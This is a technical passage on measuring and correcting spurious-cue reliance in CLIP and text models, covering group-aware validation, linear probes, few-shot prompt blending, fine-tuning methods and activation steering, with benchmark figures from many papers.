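Li, Liu and Hu nevertheless found that a small class difference went with high worst-group accuracy on all four of their benchmarks, and in further tests with different proportions of classes and groups. On CelebA, though, choosing a model by class difference gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%, against 83.5% when choosing by group labels. Choosing by average accuracy is riskier. In earlier work they cite, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 25 points compared with choosing by group labels.

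### Using labels to show when the model is unsure

Labels can also make a model's uncertainty estimates more reliable without changing its predictions. In conformal prediction, the model returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. The user uses labelled pictures to choose a threshold so that the set contains the right class in, say, 90% of cases. With two classes, a set containing both means the model can't distinguish between them for that picture.

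Octadion and colleagues found that a single threshold can hide low coverage in some groups. In one of their Waterbirds tests, the prediction sets contained the right class for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised coverage in the worst Waterbirds group to 85.4% with an ordinary linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings. Across their eight combinations of model and dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

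This takes few labels in principle. For 90% coverage, the threshold for a group with $n$ labelled pictures is the score ranked $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$ from the bottom, which exists only if $n$ is at least 9. With fewer, guaranteeing that coverage requires returning every class. The user also has to know or predict each new picture's background to apply the right threshold. Some of the improvement in coverage comes from answering "either" more often, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

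### What can stand in for labels

The simplest substitute for labels on new pictures is the model's own confidence. If its average confidence on those pictures is 80%, one might estimate its accuracy at 80%. A more careful version uses a labelled set from an earlier setting. If the model was 80% accurate there, one finds the confidence level that 80% of those earlier pictures exceeded. If 65% of the new pictures exceed that level, the estimate is 65%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proved that no such method can work without assumptions, and proposed this one for cases where the assumptions are reasonable.

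A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a correction works. Several test-time adaptation methods adjust the model to be more confident, so accuracy estimated from confidence rises whether or not real accuracy does. In their re-evaluation, Sheng and colleagues found larger gaps between confidence and accuracy with such methods than with plain CLIP. Spurious cues can also make CLIP confidently wrong in individual groups.

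Agreement between models can also substitute for labels. *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) trains several language models from different random seeds and measures how often they agree. It then uses a labelled test set to learn how agreement relates to performance, and applies that relation to unlabelled text. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies a related approach to large pretrained models.

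The method has a blind spot in two-class tasks. If two models each have accuracy $p$ and make independent errors, they agree on a share of pictures equal to

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Two binary classifiers with independent errors agree on 58% of examples when both are 70% accurate, and also when both are 30% accurate. Their agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and worst-group accuracies below 50% are common on Waterbirds. Agreement is even less informative when the models share cues. Two CLIP models that both rely on the background could agree on nearly every landbird over water and be wrong about most of them.

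Distances between classes give a rougher sign. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) measures these distances in CLIP's text and image embeddings and finds that zero-shot accuracy tends to be low where classes are close together. The distances may therefore indicate that a whole task is hard for CLIP, but they cannot show that the model uses the right features, because classes can be well separated by their backgrounds.

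In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) needed all their labelled pictures, a few per class, for fine-tuning. For validation, they tried using pictures from a public web collection that matched the class names in a search. The results were noisy. For example, a search for "lemon" also returned a yellow umbrella.

Choosing the model with the best accuracy on these web pictures always favoured the original one, since fine-tuning on the task steadily lowered that accuracy. Choosing by accuracy on the training pictures favoured the last and most overfitted version. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two. If $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is a version's accuracy on the training pictures minus the lowest such accuracy of any version, and $\Delta_{\text{web}}$ is the same for the web pictures, the score is

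$$\frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{train}}\,\Delta_{\text{web}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}}+\Delta_{\text{web}}}$$

Suppose accuracy on the training pictures rises from 68% to 85% and then 99% during fine-tuning, while accuracy on the web pictures falls from 70% to 67% and then 58%. The first and last versions score zero, because each has the lowest accuracy on one of the two sets. The middle version scores 11.8 and is selected. In a test on ImageNet, the model with the highest score was the one saved after three passes through the data, which was among the best on both ordinary and shifted test pictures.

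That test used average accuracy. Web pictures could give a misleading estimate of worst-group accuracy, because most waterbirds on the web are probably on water too. A validation set with the same correlation as the model's training data would give high scores to models that rely on the shortcut the user wants to detect.

### Measuring again when the data shift

A validation set describes the data it came from. When the data change, some of the measurements remain valid, and the work needed to update the rest depends on what has changed.

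| What has changed | What carries over | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proportions of the groups | The accuracy in each group | The new proportions |
| The pictures within a group, for example after a change of camera or season | The class definitions, but not the accuracy figures | The accuracy in every affected group |
| A new background or other cue has appeared | The figures for the old groups | The accuracy in the new groups |
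| The model, the prompts or the correction | The labelled pictures | Every accuracy figure, on the same pictures |
| What the user means by a class | The pictures and their background labels | The class labels, then every accuracy figure |

The case in the first row takes the least work. Based on the group accuracies from Peng and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP would be about 82% accurate at a dry site where 70% of the pictures show landbirds on land, 10% landbirds on water, 5% waterbirds on land and 15% waterbirds on water. At a wetland where those proportions are 20%, 40%, 5% and 35%, in the same order, it would be about 67% accurate, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture is unchanged. When only the proportions change, separate conformal thresholds for each group also remain valid, but a shared threshold does not. Settings estimated from the old mixture may need updating too.

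It can be hard to know which row applies. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) distinguishes label shift, where the class frequencies change but the pictures within each class look the same, from covariate shift, where the pictures change but each picture's correct label does not. It corrects only label shift and argues that CLIP's varied training data should reduce covariate shift. That seems optimistic when there are spurious cues. If landbirds move from woodland to lakeshores, CLIP's accuracy falls even though the class frequencies stay the same.

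Regular labelling can catch large drops in accuracy. Suppose a model was 80% accurate in its worst group, and each month someone labels 50 new pictures from that group and raises an alarm if the model gets 35 or fewer right. The alarm will go off about 95% of the time if accuracy has fallen to 60%, about 25% of the time if it has fallen only to 75%, and about 6% of the time if it hasn't changed. Some of the labels should come from a random sample of all new pictures, because checks on the known groups can miss a cue that nobody has thought of.

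## Training a small layer or fine-tuning the whole model

Someone with enough labelled pictures to do more than check a correction can train a classifier on the frozen model's embeddings or fine-tune the whole model. Both methods can raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 80%. But an ordinary linear probe can leave the worst group's accuracy far below where it started, and ordinary fine-tuning can lower accuracy on pictures unlike the training set.

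### What an ordinary linear probe learns

A linear probe has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class and scores an embedding $x$ by the inner product $\langle w_c,x\rangle$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average cross-entropy over $n$ labelled pictures:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\exp\langle w_{y_i},x_i\rangle}{\sum_c\exp\langle w_c,x_i\rangle}$$

Every picture counts equally in this average, so a rare group barely affects it. A probe that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy.

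Zhu and colleagues trained such a probe on embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.5%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 54.2% to 7.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 55.0% to 11.9%. With the larger ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 26.5% to 65.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 27.0% to 28.3% on CelebA.

Mixing two bad classifiers can give a good one. When Zhu and colleagues interpolated between the probe's weights and the prompt embeddings, ResNet-50 reached 85.6% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, far above either classifier alone. The two probably err in opposite directions, with one labeling too few people blond and the other too many. On Waterbirds, the same method reached 49.8%, slightly worse than no training.

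### Giving every group equal weight

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed that retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network can make it much more robust if all groups count equally in the training data. Discarding pictures from the larger groups or repeating pictures from the smaller ones achieves this balance. Discarding would leave 224 pictures from the Waterbirds training set, 56 per group.

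This requires group labels, and guessed labels are a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.7% for last-layer retraining on ViT-L/14 with true group labels. In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) instead used CLIP to predict the background of each training picture, and got 58.8% by discarding pictures and 66.5% by repeating them. The two papers' results for the ordinary probe on this model are within a percentage point of each other, so the labels probably explain most of the difference.

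Project-Probe-Aggregate, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, gets by without group labels on the training pictures. It needs their class labels, as does the map that Mertia and colleagues train on similar pairs. The method has three steps:

1. Flag the pictures where the background probably misleads, using the errors of the classifier described earlier, which learns from embeddings without the directions of the class prompts.
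2. Split each class into the pictures that this classifier got right and those it got wrong. With two classes, that makes four guessed groups. Train a linear layer on the full embeddings to predict the guessed group.
3. Add up the weight vectors of the groups that belong to the same class. The result is an ordinary linear classifier with one weight vector per class.

The training loss in step 2 corrects for group size. If $h_g$ is the layer's score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is that group's share of the training pictures, the loss for a picture from group $g$ is

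$$-\ln\frac{\exp(h_g+\tau\ln\beta_g)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(h_{g'}+\tau\ln\beta_{g'})}$$

where $\tau$ is usually close to 1. The added term gives large groups a head start during training. With the true group sizes, landbirds on land would start $\ln(3498/56)\approx4.1$ ahead of waterbirds on land, so the layer has to learn a much higher score for the rare group to classify its pictures correctly. In use, the head start disappears and the higher score remains.

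Worst-group accuracy on ResNet-50 shows how much each part contributes:

| How the layer was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Guessed groups, no correction for size | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Correction for size, but no removal of the class prompts in step 1 | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Correction for size, with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% |

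Correcting for group size accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds, while the gain on CelebA also depends on the better guesses from step 1. True group labels would add little on either dataset. The full method's average accuracy was 88.3% on Waterbirds and 92.1% on CelebA.

Zhu and colleagues present the final classifier as the best possible one for the average error over groups, but their proof mistakenly replaces an exponential with its exponent. The optimal rule divides each group's probability by the group's size, then adds these ratios within each class. Their classifier adds weight vectors instead, which amounts to multiplying the ratios. If the ratios are 4 and 0.1 for the two landbird groups and 1 and 1 for the two waterbird groups, landbird scores higher when they are added (4.1 against 2), but waterbird scores higher when they are multiplied (1 against 0.4). The measured gains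 don't depend on the proof.

They depend partly on labels in the validation set. For most datasets, Zhu and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose $\tau$ and decide when to stop training, which requires 1,199 pictures with group labels on Waterbirds. Fixing $\tau$ at 1 lowered worst-group accuracy there only slightly, to 82.7%, and raised average accuracy to 91.3%. BAR, the benchmark of six actions in typical places, has no validation set, so they kept the last version of the model. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 81.7% to 91.5% with ViT-L/14, though only from 74.4% to 76.8% with ResNet-50.

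### How the gain shrinks with fewer labels

FairerCLIP, the method of Dehdashtian and colleagues, learns one new mapping for image embeddings and another for text embeddings. If $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the mapped embeddings, $Y$ the class and $S$ the spurious attribute, training maximises

$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

$D$ measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero for independent quantities. The mapped embeddings should therefore contain information about the class but not the attribute, and the last term keeps image and text embeddings comparable. When one mapping is fixed, an exact formula gives the optimal choice of the other, so training alternates between them and finishes quickly. The attribute labels used for training are CLIP's own predictions.

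Dehdashtian and colleagues retrained FairerCLIP on random parts of the training set. The picture counts in this table are calculated from the size of each dataset, and the number of waterbirds on land is the average expected in a random sample.

| Share of the training set | Waterbirds pictures | Waterbirds on land among them | Worst group, Waterbirds | CelebA pictures | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
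| 5% | 240 | 3 | 65.3% | 8,100 | 73.9% |
| 25% | 1,199 | 14 | 78.7% | 40,700 | 83.9% |
| 50% | 2,398 | 28 | 81.3% | 81,400 | 84.3% |
| 75% | 3,596 | 42 | 84.1% | 122,100 | 85.6% |
| 100% | 4,795 | 56 | 87.7% | 162,800 | 86.7% |

The full-data figures are consistent with ViT-L/14, whose uncorrected worst-group accuracies in the same paper are 45.3% on Waterbirds and 72.8% on CelebA. From those baselines, 240 labelled images produced almost half of the total gain on Waterbirds. On CelebA, 8,100 images added only about one point of the 14-point gain, and most of the rest came between 8,100 and 40,700 images. The smaller changes near the bottom of the table could be due to chance, since repeated runs on the full data varied by about two points.

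FairerCLIP can also run without class labels by starting from CLIP's predictions and updating them after each round. With ViT-L/14, this version reached 78.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, about the same as with 1,199 labelled training pictures. On CelebA it reached 86.1%, as good as with every label. However, both versions used the labelled validation set to choose their settings, and the experiment reduced only the training set. Using 5% of the Waterbirds training set would therefore still require labels for 240 training pictures, plus class and background labels for about 1,200 validation pictures.

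### Blending the prompts with a few pictures

With only a handful of labels per class, many methods don't train a classifier at all. They average the embeddings of each class's labelled pictures and mix the result with the embedding of the class prompt:

$$p_c(\lambda)=\lambda\,\hat\mu_c+(1-\lambda)\,t_c$$

Here $t_c$ is the text prototype, $\hat\mu_c$ is the average embedding of $K$ labelled pictures, and $\lambda$ is the blending ratio. The classifier assigns a new picture to the class whose blend is most similar to the picture's embedding.

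The usual justification is that the text prototype is in the wrong place but free of noise, while the picture average is in the right place but noisy. If $g^2$ is the squared distance from the text prototype to the true class average and $v$ is the expected squared error of $\hat\mu_c$, the blend's expected squared error and the ratio that minimises it are

$$(1-\lambda)^2g^2+\lambda^2v,\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{g^2}{g^2+v}$$

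Li, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) tested this reasoning in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*. They combined ten datasets, five models, five values of $K$, five random draws of the labelled pictures and four kinds of prompt. After they dropped 200 combinations with too few pictures, 4,800 remained. The ratio best for squared error was 8.5 points less accurate than the ratio best for accuracy. It averaged 0.96, compared with 0.33 for the most accurate ratio, and so gave the prompts almost no weight. With two labelled pictures per class, it did 10.7 points worse than CLIP with no labels.

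The main suspect is the modality gap: CLIP puts texts and pictures in separate regions of the embedding space. About 78% of the squared distance between a text prototype and its class average is an offset that all classes share. If every prototype moves by the same vector $\Delta$, then

$$\langle x,p_c+\Delta\rangle=\langle x,p_c\rangle+\langle x,\Delta\rangle$$

and every class gains the same amount, so the winner stays the same. (With cosine similarity this holds only approximately.) The squared error nevertheless counts the whole offset against the prompts. With $g^2=1.2$ and $v=0.05$, for example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.96. Counting only the 22% that differs between classes would lower it to 0.84.

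But the shared offset is only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues subtracted it in computing the ratio, the average ratio fell to 0.83 and accuracy dropped by almost 4 points. In another test, they removed the offset from the text prototypes themselves and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. They had also predicted that models with a larger shared offset would lose more, but found the reverse. More generally, squared error doesn't measure which class scores highest. Noise that is small compared with the distance between texts and pictures can still be large compared with the difference between two breeds of dog.

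A better ratio is easy to find from the labelled pictures alone. For each of 101 values of $\lambda$, one classifies every labelled picture and keeps the value that gets the most right. The picture being classified must not contribute to its own class's average, since that would favour large ratios, so one replaces $\hat\mu_c$ for that class with

$$\frac{K\hat\mu_c-x_i}{K-1}$$

This leave-one-out method needs at least two pictures per class. Its accuracy was within 0.9 points of the accuracy achieved with the best ratio, which Li and colleagues found by searching on the test labels.

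### Probes that start from the prompts

Even the best blend lost to linear probes that use no validation data. One of these, CLAP, comes from Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*. It sets the initial weights to the text prototypes and penalises moving away from them:

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\sum_c\lambda_c\,\|t_c-w_c\|^2$$

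The strength $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP assigns to the correct class on the labelled pictures of class $c$. If this average is 0.9 for pandas and 0.2 for a rare aircraft, the panda weights stay close to the prompt while the aircraft weights can move further from it. LP++, another probe of this kind, derives its training settings from the data.

Average accuracies from Li and colleagues, for different numbers of labelled pictures per class:

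| Method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Picture averages only | 40.9% | 52.5% | 61.5% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| Blend, best ratio for squared error | – | 54.1% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Blend, leave-one-out ratio | – | 68.4% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Blend, best ratio on the test set | 68.2% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| CLAP | 69.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
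| LP++ | 66.6% | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

The probes can separate two classes along any direction, including one that avoids features that vary a lot within a class, while a blend is limited to directions between the text prototypes' difference and the picture averages' difference. In a simplified model with bell-shaped classes, Li and colleagues estimate that blends achieve 55% of the possible separation on average. Giving each class its own blending ratio didn't help on held-out pictures.

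That freedom helps only if the probe starts from good weights. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that, with one picture per class, a probe that started from random weights reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for one that started from the prompts. Li and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary logistic probe on CLIP embeddings did not beat the best blend.

None of these ten datasets is a spurious-cue benchmark, and the study doesn't report worst-group accuracy. If the embeddings of CLIP's prompts encode some background information, as they do on Waterbirds, a probe that stays close to those embeddings will keep some of that information.

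### Hidden validation labels

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues designed CLAP in response to a problem with how researchers report few-shot results. A method may train on 16 pictures per class but choose its settings on hundreds of others, sometimes on the test set itself. Tip-Adapter, a well-known example, stores the labelled pictures and raises a class's score when a new picture resembles the ones stored for that class. According to Li and colleagues, the original version searched for its two main settings on the test set.

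To test how much the choice of settings matters, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found the best settings for several methods on one dataset's test set, then used those settings on another dataset. The methods then performed worse than a simple probe that starts from the prompts, by as much as 21%. CLAP was much steadier because it uses the same configuration for every dataset.

They also gave every method one fixed configuration for 11 datasets. With 16 pictures per class on ResNet-50, Tip-Adapter averaged 64.6% and the simple probe 74.4%. In earlier results they cite, Tip-Adapter reached 75.1% when it had four more labelled pictures per class for choosing its settings. CLAP also reached 75.1% when it trained on all 20 pictures. The extra labels are valuable, so a fair comparison lets the other method train on them. Using some pictures for validation can still be worthwhile. A method that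 fine-tunes part of the network reached 77.1% with 16 pictures for training and four for validation.

Later work has extended the critique to medical images, few-shot benchmarks in general and test-time adaptation, as Li and colleagues note. They also measured how much the hidden labels help GDA, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and adds the result to the zero-shot scores. Its official code uses a labelled validation set to choose the weight of that addition. Such uncounted labels can matter more when a method trains on fewer labels. With two training pictures per class, GDA's accuracy was 70.2% when the weight was chosen on the validation set, 64.6% with a leave-one-out choice and 57.8% with a fixed weight. With 16 pictures per class, all three were within half a point of one another.

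### Why fine-tuning can lower accuracy elsewhere

Fine-tuning changes the embeddings as well as the classifier. The standard explanation of its side effects is feature distortion, which Ananya Kumar and colleagues described in 2022. A model with a single feature is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose a model computes the feature $z=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ and predicts $vz$, where $x_1$ is what photographs contain and $x_2$ is what sketches contain. Pretraining set $b_1=b_2=1$, and the right answer is $x_1+x_2$, so $v$ should be 1. We add a new last layer that starts at $v=0.2$, then fine-tune the whole model on photographs, where $x_2=0$.

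Training stops when $vb_1=1$. Small gradient steps change both factors while keeping $v^2-b_1^2$ constant, so they end at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.26$. Predictions on photographs are then perfect. On sketches, the model multiplies $x_2$ by $vb_2=0.79$ instead of 1, because training on photographs changed $v$ but not $b_2$. In a real network with many features, such distortions can change which class the model predicts.

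The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train the last layer first. With $b_1$ frozen, $v$ rises to 1, and fine-tuning then has nothing left to correct. Kumar and colleagues proposed this two-stage procedure, known as LP-FT. WiSE-FT, also from 2022, fine-tunes in the ordinary way and then averages all the weights of the network with the original ones:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

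FLYP (2023) fine-tunes CLIP without adding a new last layer. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a husky", and continues CLIP's original contrastive training, which uses matching and mismatched image-caption pairs.

### StarFT and the state of fine-tuning in 2025

*StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to FLYP's loss, aimed at spurious cues. A language model supplies phrases such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach", and StarFT appends them at random to the captions. For each picture, the original model and the model in training each produce a probability distribution over the altered captions of the other classes. The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, which is zero when they agree. If fine-tuning makes a snowy picture of a husky match "a photo of a wolf in the mountains" more strongly than before,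 the loss rises.

The table compares these methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. "Shifted" is the average over four altered versions of ImageNet: sketches; cartoons and other renditions; unusually hard photographs; and a newly collected test set. The figures with eight labels per class come from Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, who took the fine-tuning results from the FLYP paper. The figures with the full training set come from Kim and colleagues. CaRot is a 2024 method that keeps the model's scores close to those of a slowly updated copy.

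| Method | ImageNet, 8 labels per class | Shifted, 8 labels per class | ImageNet, full training set | Shifted, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.7% | 57.2% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.9% | 58.3% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| LP-FT | 71.3% | 59.9% | – | – |
| WiSE-FT | 71.2% | 60.6% | – | – |
| FLYP | 71.5% | 61.0% | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| CLAP (frozen model) | 71.8% | 59.2% | – | – |
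| CaRot | – | – | 83.1% | 63.7% |
| StarFT | – | – | 82.9% | 64.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set gained 13 points on ImageNet but left average accuracy on the shifted pictures unchanged. It gained almost 10 points on the new test set, which resembles the training pictures, and lost about 6 points each on the renditions and the hard photographs. With the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy on the shifted pictures fell from 72.0% to 65.2%. StarFT instead raised it to 76.1% and still gained almost 11 points on ImageNet.

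With eight labeled images per class, fine-tuning was hardly better than training a small layer. CLAP, which trains only a small layer, was the most accurate method on ImageNet and trailed fine-tuning by up to 1.8 points on the shifted images. The fine-tuning methods used four of the eight images per class for validation, while CLAP trained on all eight.

Most of StarFT's improvement on shifted pictures comes from staying close to the original model, rather than from targeting spurious cues. Starting from FLYP, Kim and colleagues first trained the model to stay close to the original on ordinary captions. This raised accuracy on the shifted pictures from 60.6% to 63.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2 points. Appending random words to the captions recovered most of that loss and raised accuracy on the shifted pictures to 63.8%. Using phrases about backgrounds instead raised it to 64.2%.

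The phrases may matter more for backgrounds. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet, then tested them on Waterbirds without further training. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% for the original CLIP, 27.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.5% after FLYP and 40.2% after StarFT. Average accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 90.1%. They did not repeat the test with random words. The 40.2% is less than half of what small layers trained on Waterbirds can reach.

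Training on the target task gives larger gains, even when it changes only a small part of the model. In 2023, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* compared ways of training CLIP's projection layers, the final layers that map images and text into a shared space. On Waterbirds, with a high-resolution ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% with the usual classification loss and 89.7% with CLIP's own contrastive loss. With a ResNet-50, the figures were 54.4% and 77.1%. The paper's early trials favoured leaving both encoders frozen.

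Accuracy can also improve for the wrong reasons. The same researchers compared heat maps of the regions that affect each class's score. They rated the maps on a scale where 0.5 means that those for the right and wrong class overlap the bird equally, and higher is better. For the worst group on ResNet-50, the contrastive loss lowered this rating from 0.479 to 0.128, even though accuracy rose by 32 points. A version that also pushed apart pictures with different backgrounds scored 0.587. Its worst-group accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than with the contrastive loss alone, so the difference would have been easy to miss from accuracy alone.

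### The options side by side

Zhu and colleagues report results for every kind of remedy on three benchmarks, using CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives their figures for Waterbirds, where the zero-shot correction is the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues.

| Option | Class labels for training | Group labels | What training changes | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | none | nothing | 54.2% | 92.4% |
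| Calibrated projection | none | none | nothing | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary linear probe | 4,795 | validation set | 2,048 weights | 7.9% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 4,795 | training and validation sets | 2,048 weights | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 4,795 | validation set | 4,096 weights | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4,795 | validation set | the whole network | 83.7% | 89.8% |

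The row for the calibrated projection is not quite comparable with the others. Its figures are identical to those of Chuang and colleagues, whose uncorrected model scored 39.6% in the worst group and 77.3% on average. They evidently used different prompts and weighted the groups differently. The correction gained 34 points in the worst group and 1 on average over that baseline, but compared with the first row of the table, it seems to gain 20 and lose 14. Choosing the strength of the correction also required some labels.

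The row for full fine-tuning is also uncertain, in its case because Zhu and colleagues don't state the loss or the settings. They include it among extensions of their method, so it presumably uses the same correction for group size. Its worst-group accuracy is 0.6 points below that of the small layer, a difference of four pictures in a test group of 642 waterbirds. On CelebA, full fine-tuning was 0.7 points ahead in the worst group and 1.1 on average. How a method weights the groups matters more here than how much of the network it trains.

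Training a small layer takes far less compute than fine-tuning the whole model, because it can reuse stored embeddings instead of running every picture through the whole network on each pass. Zhu and colleagues give no training times, but Dehdashtian and colleagues timed several methods on ViT-L/14 embeddings. An ordinary probe took 157 seconds on Waterbirds and about 40 minutes on CelebA. FairerCLIP took 32 seconds and just under 4 minutes. A contrastive adapter, a small network trained to give pictures of the same class similar embeddings across groups, took 20 minutes and almost 6 hours.

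On ViT-L/14, labels give a smaller gain over the best zero-shot correction. Project-Probe-Aggregate reached 87.2% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, and last-layer retraining with group labels reached 89.7%. PRISM, which trains on written scenes, came close with 84.2% in its developers' tests, but it reached only 67.9% when Mertia and colleagues re-tested it.

Waterbirds is also a task that CLIP's embeddings already suit. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on two specialised tasks where its initial accuracy is low. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 8.7% to 45.2% on iWildCam, which contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and from 20.4% to 68.6% on FMoW, which contains satellite pictures. StarFT reached 50.1% on iWildCam and 68.4% on FMoW. The gains on FMoW are far larger than any that prompts or projections have achieved there. Kim and colleagues didn't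 test a linear probe on either task, so we don't know how much of the gain a small layer could have provided.

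## Correcting language models without retraining

Text classifiers pick up spurious cues too. A toxic-comment classifier, for example, may treat any mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity. If the classifier compares embeddings, as CLIP does, the corrections used for images work almost unchanged. Models that generate text are harder to correct because they compute new internal vectors for every token (a word or part of a word) they read or write.

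### RoboShot on text

Adila and colleagues also tested RoboShot on four text datasets in 2023. CivilComments and HateXplain contain posts to classify by toxicity, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious attribute. The third dataset contains Amazon reviews, and the fourth contains sentences to classify by gender. The classifiers used embeddings from BERT, an early language model, or from OpenAI's Ada. RoboShot only removed harmful directions in these tests, because harmful and helpful cues are harder to tell apart in text. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes results from asking ChatGPT for the class directly.

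| Dataset | BERT | BERT, corrected | Ada | Ada, corrected | ChatGPT, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 33.3% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 19.2% |
| HateXplain | 0.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Amazon | 64.2% | 64.4% | 63.4% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
| Gender Bias | 83.7% | 84.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 86.6% |

For the two datasets with the larger gains, in the first two rows, Adila and colleagues built the spurious directions from the datasets' own annotations of which groups each post mentions, not from a language model's guesses. In the last two rows, where a language model did name the cues, the gain was at most 1.2 points. The evidence that RoboShot can correct text classifiers from class names alone is therefore weak.

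Asking ChatGPT directly worked better on the last two datasets and worse on the first two. On CivilComments it had the highest average accuracy, 85.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 19.2%. Corrected BERT reached 42.3% in the worst group, but its average of 49.7% is about chance. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores don't indicate how a current model would do.

### The same remedies in another form

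The simplest correction for a model that follows instructions is to name the bias in the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several wordings, such as telling the model to ignore race and gender, or asking what it would have decided without knowing them. Another version has the model first rewrite the case without explicitly mentioning race or gender.

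The counterpart of projection changes the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide.

With a few labels, a user can put labelled examples in the prompt or use labelled pairs of texts to find a direction in the model's activations. For example, a polite comment about a religion, labelled "not toxic", helps to show the model what the class means. None of the experiments described below isolates the effect of such examples. Fine-tuning works as described earlier, though many people use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

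### Steering and erasing

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes activation steering in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. The simplest vector is the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over many examples gives a more reliable one. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the average activations for two sets of texts, then

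$$v=r_+-r_-,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $h$ is an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Steering pushes the model towards one side of the concept. To make a model ignore an attribute, one erases the attribute instead, either by projection or by affine editing, which moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. With $u$ for the attribute's direction, rescaled to length 1,

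$$h'=h-(\langle h,u\rangle-b)\,u,\qquad b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

Suppose the average component along $u$ is 9 for texts about women and 11 for texts about men. Affine editing sets the component to 10 for every text, while projection sets it to 0. Both remove the difference, but 0 is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that projection severely impaired Google's Gemma-3 models, whereas affine editing left them usable.

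A difference between averages also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, just as an estimated background direction captures information about the bird. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the directions along which the concept varies and suppresses those it shares with other concepts. This improved on the plain difference by up to 151%. In long conversations it performed as well as a system prompt (a standing instruction), while the effect of other steering methods drifted.

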